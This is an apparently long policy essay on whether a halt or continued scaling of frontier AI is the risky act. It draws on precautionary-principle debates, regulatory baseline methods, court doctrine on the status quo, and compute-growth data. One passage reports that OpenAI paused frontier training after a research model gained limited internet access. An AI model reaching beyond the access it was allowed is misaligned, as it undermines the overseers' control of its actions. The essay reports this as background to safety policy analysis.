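# New-source bias and the choice of baseline in judging whether halting or continuing AI is the risky act

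## The dispute over halting AI and the terms used in it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Continued scaling means that companies keep training and deploying more capable systems at roughly the present pace. Some researchers and campaigners instead want a halt, which would stop the development of more capable systems for a fixed time, until developers meet a stated condition, or indefinitely. The two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is and about how to choose between the two courses when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst outcomes. Lawyers, economists and psychologists had studied how to make such choices for decades before the present AI systems existed.

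### The argument for a halt and the symmetry objection

In its plainest form, the argument for a halt has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Continued scaling carries a risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify.
2. Nobody should take a course that carries such a risk.
3. Therefore continued scaling should stop.

Critics answer with the symmetry objection, which adds three more lines:

4. A halt also carries a risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify.
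5. By premise 2, therefore, nobody should halt either.
6. Society must do one or the other, so premise 2 gives no guidance and the argument for a halt proves nothing.

People who agree that the risk from AI is hard to measure draw opposite conclusions about policy. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that published probabilities of extinction from AI are speculation expressed as numbers and a poor basis for policy. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that governments have often regulated hazards they could not measure. He recommended maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, to support safety requirements for developers rather than a halt. *An International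 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, citing "fundamental uncertainty" as grounds for restrictions on research and a halt that could last for decades.

Several arguments support premise 4. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) responds to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might cure most of what kills them. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that research on making AI systems behave as intended is so bound up with research on making them more capable that a halt might stall both. A halt could also create an overhang, in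 which computing power accumulates unused and then drives very fast progress once the halt ends.

Premises 1 and 4 both leave out a comparison. Saying that a course of action adds a risk means comparing it with some other course of events. That other course is the baseline against which a judge counts an option's harms and benefits. For example, a 2 per cent pay rise in a year when prices rise by 3 per cent is a gain compared with last year's wage but a loss compared with what that wage could buy.

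How many of Bostrom's 170,000 daily deaths count against a halt depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world in which AI stays at its present level, those deaths occur anyway, so a halt adds none of them, while continued scaling adds a chance of catastrophe. If the baseline is a world in which scaling continues and speeds up medical progress, a halt adds every death that the better medicine would have prevented. Advocates of a halt tend to state premise 1 relative to present-day AI, and critics tend to state premise 4 relative to continued progress. Line 5 then combines the two premises as if they shared a baseline. But a halt that ended in a sudden leap in capability, one of the hazards on the critics' list, could do harm relative to either baseline.

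A judge can instead count every harm on each course, with no baseline. Bostrom takes this route when he denies that the choice lies "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". Premise 4 is then easy to grant, but premise 2 becomes absurd because every course carries some risk. The judge has to ask which total is larger, as Bostrom does. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it succeeds, and a launch today kills everyone with probability *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success brought only 60 years, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent. The model shows that one course can be better than the other even when both are risky, but it is a weak guide to policy because it counts only people now alive and offers only two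 choices, launching at once or never.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes the same point from the opposite direction, using a model in which a timed halt can lower total risk. A 12-month pause at the start of its scenario adds 0.028 to accumulated hazard during the pause and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. The two effects cancel out if the pause begins at about month 13, and a later pause raises total risk. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, including that the hazard of each advance is proportional to its speed. If hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, the rapid catch-up after a pause could add risk.

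### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Premise 2 is a version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. These rules vary considerably in strength.

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It tells governments not to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because scientists are not yet certain. In his working paper *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts such versions but calls them a truism, useful mainly against people who demand proof of harm before any action.

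The usual example of a strong version of the precautionary principle is the Wingspread Declaration of January 1998. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the account by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, 32 scholars, activists and treaty negotiators took part. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public. Unlike the Rio text, this wording does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost. Shifting the burden of proof is the larger change, and Sunstein notes that its force depends on what the proponent must show. They also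 called for a study of the full range of alternatives, "including no action", a clause that people who quote the declaration often omit.

Sunstein borrows a finer classification from the lawyer Richard Stewart. In its mildest form, the principle permits regulation under uncertainty. Stricter forms require a margin of safety or the best available technology. The strictest, prohibitory form bans any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. A demand that AI developers stop until they can prove their next system safe takes this prohibitory form.

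Applying even a strong version of the precautionary principle to AI requires a decision about scope: whether to judge each decision separately or the whole series together. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes this point in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of catastrophe and brings real benefits, so the principle may permit it, or even require it. But the accumulated risk of the whole series may be large enough for the principle to forbid it. The principle does not settle which scope is right. Premise 1 refers to "continued scaling", so it already assumes that the series is the right scope.

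### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no direction. On his reading, governments must regulate anything that might harm people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost, provided the risk has some minimal scientific plausibility. But regulation itself nearly always creates a possible risk of this kind, so the principle, applied evenly, forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between.

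He describes three ways a precaution can do harm. It may take away a benefit, as strict drug testing does when it protects patients from bad medicines but delays their access to good ones. It may replace one hazard with another, as when a country that bans nuclear power burns more coal. And its cost alone may shorten lives by making people poorer, because poorer people are less healthy.

His case of arsenic in American drinking water combines the last two. A stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year. On the worst assumptions, over a hundred people a year were dying under the existing limit; on more optimistic ones, the stricter limit would have saved as few as six. Researchers whom Sunstein cites estimated that society loses one life for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million it spends on regulation. At those rates, the cost of the rule would lead to about 29, 13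 or 4 deaths a year. Sunstein endorses none of these estimates and says that the whole effect is in dispute, but under a principle of acting on speculative evidence, they have to be considered. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would close some water companies and drive their customers to private wells with even more arsenic.

The symmetry objection is this argument applied to AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, argues that restricting AI would also mean losing its benefits, and that nobody can yet tell which loss would be worse. Philosophers have tried to repair the principle so that it no longer forbids everything. Sunstein accepts that an amended version might avoid this problem, though he expects it to look more and more like an ordinary weighing of harms on both sides. He favors that weighing, and is just as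 critical of the opposite rule of thumb, that societies are resilient and can absorb most shocks.

### Why the principle still seems to give guidance

If the strong principle forbids everything, its popularity needs explaining. Sunstein argues that people who apply it see only part of the situation, and he gives five reasons why.

Two of these, loss aversion and a belief in a benign nature, work by fixing a baseline. Loss aversion is the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes a gain of the same size. In the classic experiments, people who had received a coffee mug valued it far more than people who had not. People normally count losses and gains from the status quo, so they give great weight to the harm that a new technology might bring and very little to the benefits that a ban would forgo. The belief in a benign nature, which Sunstein treats as a special form of loss aversion, takes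 a world without human interference as the baseline and assumes that this world is safe, although, as he observes, sunlight is natural and is associated with skin cancer.

"Status quo" can mean the existing state or the existing trend. When a landlord raises the rent by 5 per cent every year, the existing state is this year's rent and the existing trend is the yearly increase. A rent freeze keeps the state and breaks the trend. A halt to AI would likewise keep capability at its current level but end its growth. Loss aversion will therefore turn people against scaling if they measure losses from the AI they have now, and against a halt if they have come to expect steady improvement.

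The remaining three reasons lead people to overlook some of the risks, whatever baseline they use. One is the availability heuristic, judging a hazard by how easily examples come to mind. Arsenic is well known as a poison, but it takes several steps of reasoning to see the danger of driving households to private wells.

Probability neglect is the habit of reacting to how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how likely it is. In one experiment, people would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, but $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Sunstein says hope has the same effect as fear, so a vivid picture of universal cures can distort judgement as readily as one of extinction.

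System neglect is the failure to consider an intervention's effects beyond its target. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region, and many of them, including highly educated participants, caused disasters, for example by adding cattle until the land was overgrazed. Ignoring an overhang when planning a halt would be an error of this kind, and so would ignoring how the spread of AI affects the institutions that are supposed to control it.

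None of this shows that fear of AI is exaggerated. Sunstein thinks people misjudge global warming in several of these ways, and he also thinks the facts seem to justify strong controls on it.

In discussing loss aversion, Sunstein adds that people tolerate familiar risks far more readily than unfamiliar ones, even when the two are statistically equal. People worry little about driving, which kills tens of thousands a year, but a great deal about newly introduced chemicals. New-source bias means holding new hazards to stricter standards than existing hazards of similar or greater size, a pattern that the lawyer Peter Huber traced in regulation. Some extra caution towards new hazards is reasonable because their probabilities are often unknown, and Sunstein claims only that public concern goes beyond what this would justify. To accuse people who want to halt AI of new-source bias, a critic therefore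 needs some evidence that the dangers of AI are no larger than the old dangers people tolerate, and the two sides disagree about whether they are.

### The dispute in late 2026 and the steps of a judgement

In 2026, campaigners and theorists still disagreed about whether to halt AI. A commenter on the forum post *AI pause the case for ASAP* announced that more than 110 people would march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July to ask for public commitments on pausing. Bostrom's paper from the same year favours moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes how interest groups urge both the precautionary principle and a rival "innovation principle" on governments. If *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is even roughly right about timing, a pause that would lower risk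 now could raise it a little over a year later.

A careful judge would take the following steps, in this order:

1. Fix a baseline, using the methods of agencies and courts.
2. Decide whether continued scaling or a halt is the status quo, and say whether that means the existing state or the existing trend.
3. Identify where the law treats new hazards more strictly than old ones.
4. Look at the measured effects of exempting old sources from the rules for new ones.
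5. Check whether AI faces a stricter standard than the risks it might replace.
6. Test any preference for the status quo by asking whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad, and why.
7. Compare a halt with continued scaling under more than one baseline.
8. Assign the burden of proof and record the decision with its reasons.
9. State which conclusions about halting and continuing the evidence supports.

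## Fixing a baseline: how agencies and courts do it

American regulators, environmental reviewers and judges often have to compare a proposed act with doing nothing. Because conditions usually change even when no one acts, each group has had to define "doing nothing". Their definitions differ, and each has its own typical errors.

### Regulatory analysis: the world without the rule

Before a US agency issues a major rule, it has to estimate the rule's costs and benefits. In Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993 and still in force, President Clinton told agencies to include "the alternative of not regulating" among the options they assess. In Circular A-4, its guidance on how to make these estimates, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed rule.

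An agency that follows the Circular works through four steps:

1. It describes present conditions, including the rules already in force and how far people comply with them.
2. It projects those conditions over the years in which the new rule would operate, allowing for changes in markets, in other regulations and in any outside factor that affects the result.
3. It projects the same years with the new rule in place.
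4. It subtracts one projection from the other to find the effect of the rule.

The baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the rule, because the agency wants to know what the rule itself would cause. Suppose factories are already replacing a dangerous machine with a safer one. An analyst who compared injuries before and after a safety rule would credit the rule with preventing injuries that the factories would have prevented anyway. OMB lets an agency forecast that the future will resemble the present, but the agency must still include the future effects of policies that the government has already adopted.

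EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) uses the existing requirements for emissions from oil and gas wells as its baseline. It compares them with the agency's proposed changes and projects the difference from 2027 to 2050. Relative to that baseline, the proposal increases both economic surplus (roughly, the net gain to buyers and sellers) and emissions. The same proposal would count as a cut in emissions if the baseline were no requirements at all, provided the remaining standards still limited emissions.

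The version of Circular A-4 now in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it with a longer revision in November 2023. In a January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump told OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the older text. OMB did so that February, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025). In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), the economist Joseph Cordes, who had reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, explains that he still found the 2003 text useful but thought OMB could have improved it.

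The two versions differ less on baselines than the argument over them might suggest. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a research group at George Washington University, compared the 2003 text with the draft revision and found that both encouraged a "no-action" baseline and a forecast of the world without the rule. The main difference concerned rules that carry out a statute, for which the draft recommended, in certain circumstances, a baseline that already includes what the statute requires.

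That choice can greatly change a rule's apparent cost. Suppose a new statute obliges firms to spend $100 million, and the agency's rule adds details that cost another $10 million. The rule costs $110 million compared with the world before the statute, but $10 million compared with the world after it. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and an agency that wants its rule to look cheap will prefer the smaller one. Dudley, who once ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, objected that the 2023 draft no longer required agencies to present the costs of actions they called non-discretionary. In the 2003 text, OMB tells agencies to use the world before the statute as the baseline when much of a rule merely restates requirements that would take effect without it.

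When several baselines are reasonable and the choice between them makes a large difference, OMB says agencies should consider reporting results against each. The Circular's example is a 1998 EPA rule on the disposal of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. One of the EPA's baselines followed the literal wording of its 1979 rule, and another followed how officials had been applying that rule just before the change. The results showed how much the cost of the programme depended on the EPA's enforcement policy.

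Many agencies have done much less. In *Baselines*, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, calls on agencies to back a baseline with their own data or published research. It scored 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 on this point, and the average was 2.4 out of 5. Its reviewers gave four rules a zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and 15 a one because the agency had asserted a baseline with little or no support. The scores are old and come from a group generally sceptical of regulation, but it is easy to check whether an agency gave any evidence for its baseline.

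A stale forecast is harder to spot because it may have been sound at first. The simplest test is to compare its projections for past years with the records. If an agency projected 500 accidents for last year and the records show 380, it should not keep using the old forecast as its baseline. A flat projection is also suspect if the recorded figures have been steadily rising or falling.

Budget rules can give agencies a motive to skew the baseline. Trump's order restoring the 2003 Circular also required the total added cost of new regulations in fiscal year 2025, counting repeals, to be "significantly less than zero". An agency under such a cap can claim larger savings from repealing a rule if its baseline assumes every firm fully obeys it. If half the firms were ignoring the rule, much of the claimed saving would not occur.

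### Environmental review: two meanings of "no action"

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before taking them, but not to pick the least harmful option. For decades, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, required every full study to cover "the alternative of no action". Agencies asked what that meant, and CEQ (1981) gave two answers, depending on the proposal, in a memorandum known as the "Forty Questions".

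When an agency revises an ongoing programme, such as a plan for managing public land, "no action" means continuing with present management. The agency compares the projected effects of each new plan with those of the existing one. CEQ dismissed a comparison with no management at all as "a useless academic exercise".

If somebody proposes a project, such as a new road, "no action" means the project does not go ahead. The agency then compares the effects of permitting the project with the effects of refusing it.

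CEQ wanted agencies to count the predictable effects of refusing a project. For example, if refusing permission for a railway to a facility would lead people to build a road and send more trucks along it, the study of "no action" should include the trucks. The "no action" alternative is therefore also a forecast, and it may involve more pollution than building the railway.

CEQ explained that the no-action case is a benchmark against which officials can measure the size of the other options' effects. It therefore required agencies to analyze that case even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act and inaction was no longer lawful.

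The two meanings give different results when a project already exists but needs fresh permission. In *American Rivers v. FERC* (2000), conservation groups challenged new licences for old hydroelectric works on the McKenzie River in Oregon. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had used the river's current state, with the works in place, as its baseline. The groups wanted the baseline to be the river as it would have been without the works. A federal appeals court sided with the Commission. As a result, damage the works had done decades earlier did not count as an effect of the new licences, and any improvement in fish passage counted as a gain, whereas the same licences would have continued a loss under the groups' baseline.

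A baseline can also contain part of the proposal it is supposed to test. After a court found the National Park Service's 2000 plan for the Merced River in Yosemite unlawful, the Service prepared a revised plan and built elements of the 2000 plan into the no-action alternative. In *Friends of Yosemite Valley v. Kempthorne* (2008), an appeals court rejected this because a no-action alternative is meaningless if it assumes the plan under review. Anything included in both the proposal and the baseline appears to have no effect when the two are compared. A reader can detect the error by checking whether anything the agency proposes already appears under "no action".

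The "Forty Questions" no longer have official standing. They explained regulations without adding requirements, and CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) eliminated those regulations that January, after an interim rule in 2025. In June 2026 CEQ withdrew 18 guidance memos issued between 1976 and 2024, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and CEQ's copy of the "Forty Questions" is now stamped "withdrawn". The Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026) leaves open whether CEQ will update, reissue or replace the withdrawn documents. Agencies meanwhile follow their own procedures.

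The no-action alternative is still in the statute. When Congress amended NEPA in 2023, it told agencies to analyse any negative environmental impacts of not carrying out the proposal. That wording addresses the harm that inaction causes, but not the harm it avoids.

Two later changes weaken the benchmark. In February 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, CEQ advised agencies to consider the no-action alternative only if it is "feasible". Under the 1981 guidance, an agency had to study inaction even when it could not choose it. CEQ's September 2025 guidance, which followed a Supreme Court decision that May, also excuses agencies from considering effects that a third party would initiate. If an agency applied that to refusals as well as to approvals, it could leave out the trucks in the railway example, and refusing the railway would look cleaner than it is.

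### Injunctions: the last uncontested status

A preliminary injunction is a court order that controls what the parties may do until trial. To get one in federal court, a party must normally show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008).

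Courts also say that the purpose of such an order is to preserve the status quo, which they usually define as the last uncontested status before the dispute began. If a man builds a wall across his neighbour's drive on Monday and the neighbour sues on Tuesday, the status quo is the open drive, even though the wall is already there. Otherwise, either side could improve its position by acting quickly before the judge heard the case. Several courts demand a stronger case from a party who asks them to change the status quo than from one who asks them to keep it.

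Judges have long disagreed about whether the status quo can be a course of conduct. William Howard Taft, later president and chief justice, thought it could. In an 1893 case, railway companies had stopped exchanging freight with another line during a strike. Taft ordered them to keep handling it, and wrote that the status quo is sometimes "a condition not of rest, but of action". Preserving the situation as he found it, with the freight standing still, would have caused the injury that the order was meant to prevent. The continued scaling of AI is a condition of action in Taft's sense, though that alone does not make it the right baseline.

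The judges of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, split on a similar point in 2004. A small religious group used a tea containing a banned hallucinogen in its ceremonies, and customs agents had seized a shipment. Some judges defined the status quo as the group's practice before the seizure, and others defined it as the government's enforcement of its drug laws. Both activities were ongoing, but they could not both continue. The court upheld an injunction for the group without agreeing on which was the status quo.

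The choice of baseline had more effect in *North American Soccer League v. United States Soccer Federation* (2018). The federation decides each year which division a professional league belongs to. It had placed the league in Division II for several years, including the 2017 season, but refused to do so for 2018. The league sued under competition law and asked for an order keeping it in Division II until trial, arguing that this would simply preserve its existing rank. The Second Circuit, another appeals court, disagreed, reasoning that the designation covered only 2017 and that an order for 2018 would give the league something it did not yet have.

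Because the court saw the request as one to change the status quo, the league had to show a clear or substantial likelihood of winning. It had shown irreparable harm but could not meet this stricter test, and it lost. It cancelled its 2018 season and never played again.

The hydroelectric works in Oregon had also depended on a permission that ran out, but the baseline in that case had them still operating. The difference comes from the background law, because Congress had provided that such works keep running on yearly licences until the Commission decides, whereas nothing extended the league's designation. Without a new decision, the works would keep running and the designation would lapse. Both courts ended up with these outcomes as their baselines, though neither explained its choice in those terms.

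The definition helps even less when the dispute is about a new law. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), Justice Brett Kavanaugh observed that the status quo might be the situation before the legislature passed the law, after it passed but before any court blocked it, or after a court had blocked it. He thought each defensible and found no good general answer. Lawyers can therefore choose the date that suits their client. A sign of this is that one party's date falls before the disputed event and the other's falls after it.

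Some judges and scholars would give the status quo much less weight. In *Canal Authority v. Callaway* (1974), the Fifth Circuit held that courts should concentrate on preventing irreparable injury, and that they may have to alter the status quo if it is itself doing the damage. The law professor John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that a court should try to minimise the irreparable loss of legal rights that its own mistakes might cause. Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the injunction if

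*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

where *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses, and *H*_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants. Take a plaintiff with a 40 per cent chance of winning, who stands to lose $500,000 against the defendant's $200,000. The left side is $200,000 and the right side is $120,000, so the court should grant the order even though the plaintiff will probably lose the case.

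Posner's formula has no term for the status quo, so a judge who uses it does not need to ask who is proposing the change. The judge still needs a baseline, because each harm is measured from the position the party was legally entitled to, which nobody will know for certain until the trial is over. The judge also has to put numbers on the harms and the chance of success, whereas under the older approach the judge only had to choose the date that defined the status quo.

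### Static and trend baselines: an example

A static baseline holds conditions at their current level, and a trend baseline extends the current trend. Suppose a measure of public benefit stands at 200 and has been growing by 6 per cent a year. A proposed policy would slow its growth to 2 per cent a year. The figures after five years are as follows.

| | Value after five years | Effect of the policy against this baseline |
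|---|---|---|
| With the policy | 221 | |
| Static baseline | 200 | gain of 21 |
| Trend baseline | 268 | loss of 47 |

Supporters can truthfully say that the public will be better off under the policy than it is today, while opponents can say that it will be worse off than it would have been without the policy. Under OMB's method, the opponents have the better baseline, but only if the 6 per cent growth would have continued. If growth would have fallen below 2 per cent anyway, the policy is a gain under that method too.

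A second policy that brought the measure to 240 would gain 40 against the static baseline and lose 28 against the trend. It beats the first policy by 19 on either baseline, because changing the baseline shifts both results by the same amount. A judge can therefore use either baseline to rank the two policies, but the choice matters under a rule against causing any loss, which allows both policies on the static baseline and neither on the trend.

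## Deciding whether continued scaling or a halt is the status quo

In that example, the static and trend baselines differ by about a third after five years. For AI, they differ by more than that within one year because the computing power developers use is growing so fast. The two meanings of "status quo" give a judge very different baselines.

### How far the trend and the frozen state diverge

The research group Epoch AI tracks sales of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), its analyst Josh You estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, his colleague Luke Emberson finds that the total capacity available has grown about 3.3-fold a year since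 2022, a period that includes the surge.

The difference between chip sales and the total stock of chips matters in discussions of freezing AI. Suppose sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year for some time and no chips wear out. If today's total is 1, the future total depends on sales as follows.

| Future chip sales | Total after one year | Total after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sales stop | 1.0 | 1.0 |
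| Sales stay at today's rate | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.3 |

Freezing sales at today's rate would still give the world 80 per cent more AI computing power in a year.

Companies have also signed contracts that assume growth. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, about $1.3 trillion of it in lease payments, according to Bloomberg. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese news report on Bloomberg's count, puts Alphabet's share at over $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Meta will pay for some of its data centres for up to 30 years. The total includes items unrelated to AI, such as content licences, and a data centre can run old models as well as train new ones. The contracts are good evidence that these companies expect to keep expanding, but they do not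 show how quickly AI will become more capable.

The trend could also break without a halt. The pseudonymous essayist wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that AI progress looks exponential mainly because investment has grown so much, and that investors are easily scared off. If that is right, a forecast that extends the curve is too confident, although long leases make a sudden retreat expensive.

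The frozen state is just as hard to define. A company that stops training better models can still run many more copies of the ones it has. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology. The same research group estimates that as many as 2 billion agents could soon exist, if they run on cheap models. Even if those agents were no more capable than today's, the world would be very different.

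### What a halt would stop and what it would leave running

The word "halt" covers acts that differ in who stops, for how long and what else continues. Three examples show the range.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter whose signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer and more accurate, and said they were not asking for a pause in AI development generally. The laboratories did not pause, but if they had, companies could still have sold GPT-4, factories could still have made chips, and researchers could still have improved algorithms as long as they did not train a more powerful system.

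The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It could affect deployment as well as training, because a system already on sale might have a precursor trait. The magazine *Reason* objected that November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. A pause on "development", in the ordinary sense, would also cover research on algorithms. A ban on certain AI systems would not itself stop chip production, though it would reduce demand for chips. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

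OpenAI carried out a far smaller halt from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. The pause did not apply to products OpenAI had already released, to its competitors or to chip makers, and it still allowed research on algorithms that did not involve OpenAI's most capable models. In *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, Parekh (2026) counted it as OpenAI's second training pause since July.

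An argument for or against one of these halts may not apply to another. An 11-day pause in training at one company could not plausibly delay a cure for cancer by decades, nor could it give society time to adapt to superintelligence.

Many campaigners now want a longer pause than the 2023 letter called for, with similar exceptions. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs at a conference in November 2026. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models and develop narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The campaign group PauseAI takes a similar position in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, and would lift the pause when there is broad agreement that developers know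 how to build frontier AI safely.

A long AI halt that let chip development continue could build up a large overhang. PauseAI quotes a calculation that chips double in performance per dollar every two and a half years, so a given budget would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. PauseAI would therefore pause relevant hardware improvements too. It also supports pausing algorithmic improvements, but concedes that governments would find this harder to enforce.

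In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why a halt that stops large training runs but not algorithm research holds capability still only for a while. Inspectors can track chips, which come from a few suppliers, much more easily than ideas. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the inspectors produces a more capable system.

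The effects of a halt also depend on who takes part. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that if the leading companies stopped alone, those behind would catch up, and all of them would then take more risks. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could announce a conditional pause, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume training if no one followed. Decker's objection applies less to a conditional pause because the company would give up only part of its lead. How much of the industry a national halt would cover depends on the country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to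 China.

### Five candidate baselines

If the baseline is that the present trend continues, a halt is the act that needs defending, because it takes away benefits that people would otherwise have had. This baseline is closest to official American practice, in which an agency forecasts what would happen without its proposed rule. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, uses it when he describes a halt as shutting off the main source of future growth.

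But a forecast has to include the trend's dangers as well as its benefits. If continued scaling has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and a halt has a 5 per cent chance, then the halt reduces the risk by 5 percentage points relative to the trend baseline. Someone who counts the medicines that a halt would delay, but not the catastrophes it would prevent, leaves out part of the forecast. A realistic forecast of continued scaling also includes some short halts by individual companies, since OpenAI has already paused more than once.

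**One baseline is that AI capability stays at its present level.** People know roughly what present AI does, so they can use this baseline without guessing what future systems will be like. PauseAI reasons from it when it describes the downside of pausing too early as missing out on benefits. Against this baseline, continued scaling is the risky act because it adds new dangers.

This baseline fails if the judge assumes the rest of the world stays still. Companies deploy more AI agents, prices fall, criminals learn to use the tools they have, and people go on dying of diseases that better AI might have cured. The judge also has to choose a date for the freeze. PauseAI would restrict models expected to be more capable than GPT-4, the most capable model in 2023. By late 2026, that limit would stop companies from developing new models much less capable than those they already sell. A freeze could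 also be set at the level of the models on sale or of the stronger ones that companies keep for their own use.

**Present law continues.** In most places developers may train larger models without permission, and governments, as Parekh observes, have mostly been debating, drafting and waiting. Lawyers often measure harm against what a person is already entitled to do, and by that measure a compulsory halt is the intrusive act. Max Hodak, who runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, reasoned this way when he told Hendrycks that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". *AI pause will likely backfire* likewise places the burden of proof on supporters of a moratorium because governments do not pause most new technologies.

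Legality is poor evidence of safety, especially when legislators have not yet decided what to do about the activity. Current law also permits companies to stop. OpenAI needed no new statute to pause, and its pause took away no one's rights. Using current law as the baseline therefore counts against compulsory halts but not voluntary ones.

**Nobody faces superintelligence.** This baseline resembles the last uncontested status that courts look for, since everyone now alive has lived without superintelligence and many object to its creation. It fits the Sanders and Casar bill and makes building superintelligence the risky act. Unlike a freeze, it lets capability keep growing up to some limit, so a better medical AI system, for example, would not depart from the baseline.

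Public opinion gives it some support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. However, people who want slower development do not necessarily want a permanent limit.

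The main difficulty is that nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins. Legislators who want to stop before that point have to ban earlier systems, as Sanders and Casar do by using precursor traits, and a cautious list of such traits may cover systems already in use. A world without superintelligence is not safe either. Wolajacy thinks never building it would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and Bostrom compares the decision to one about risky surgery for a dying patient.

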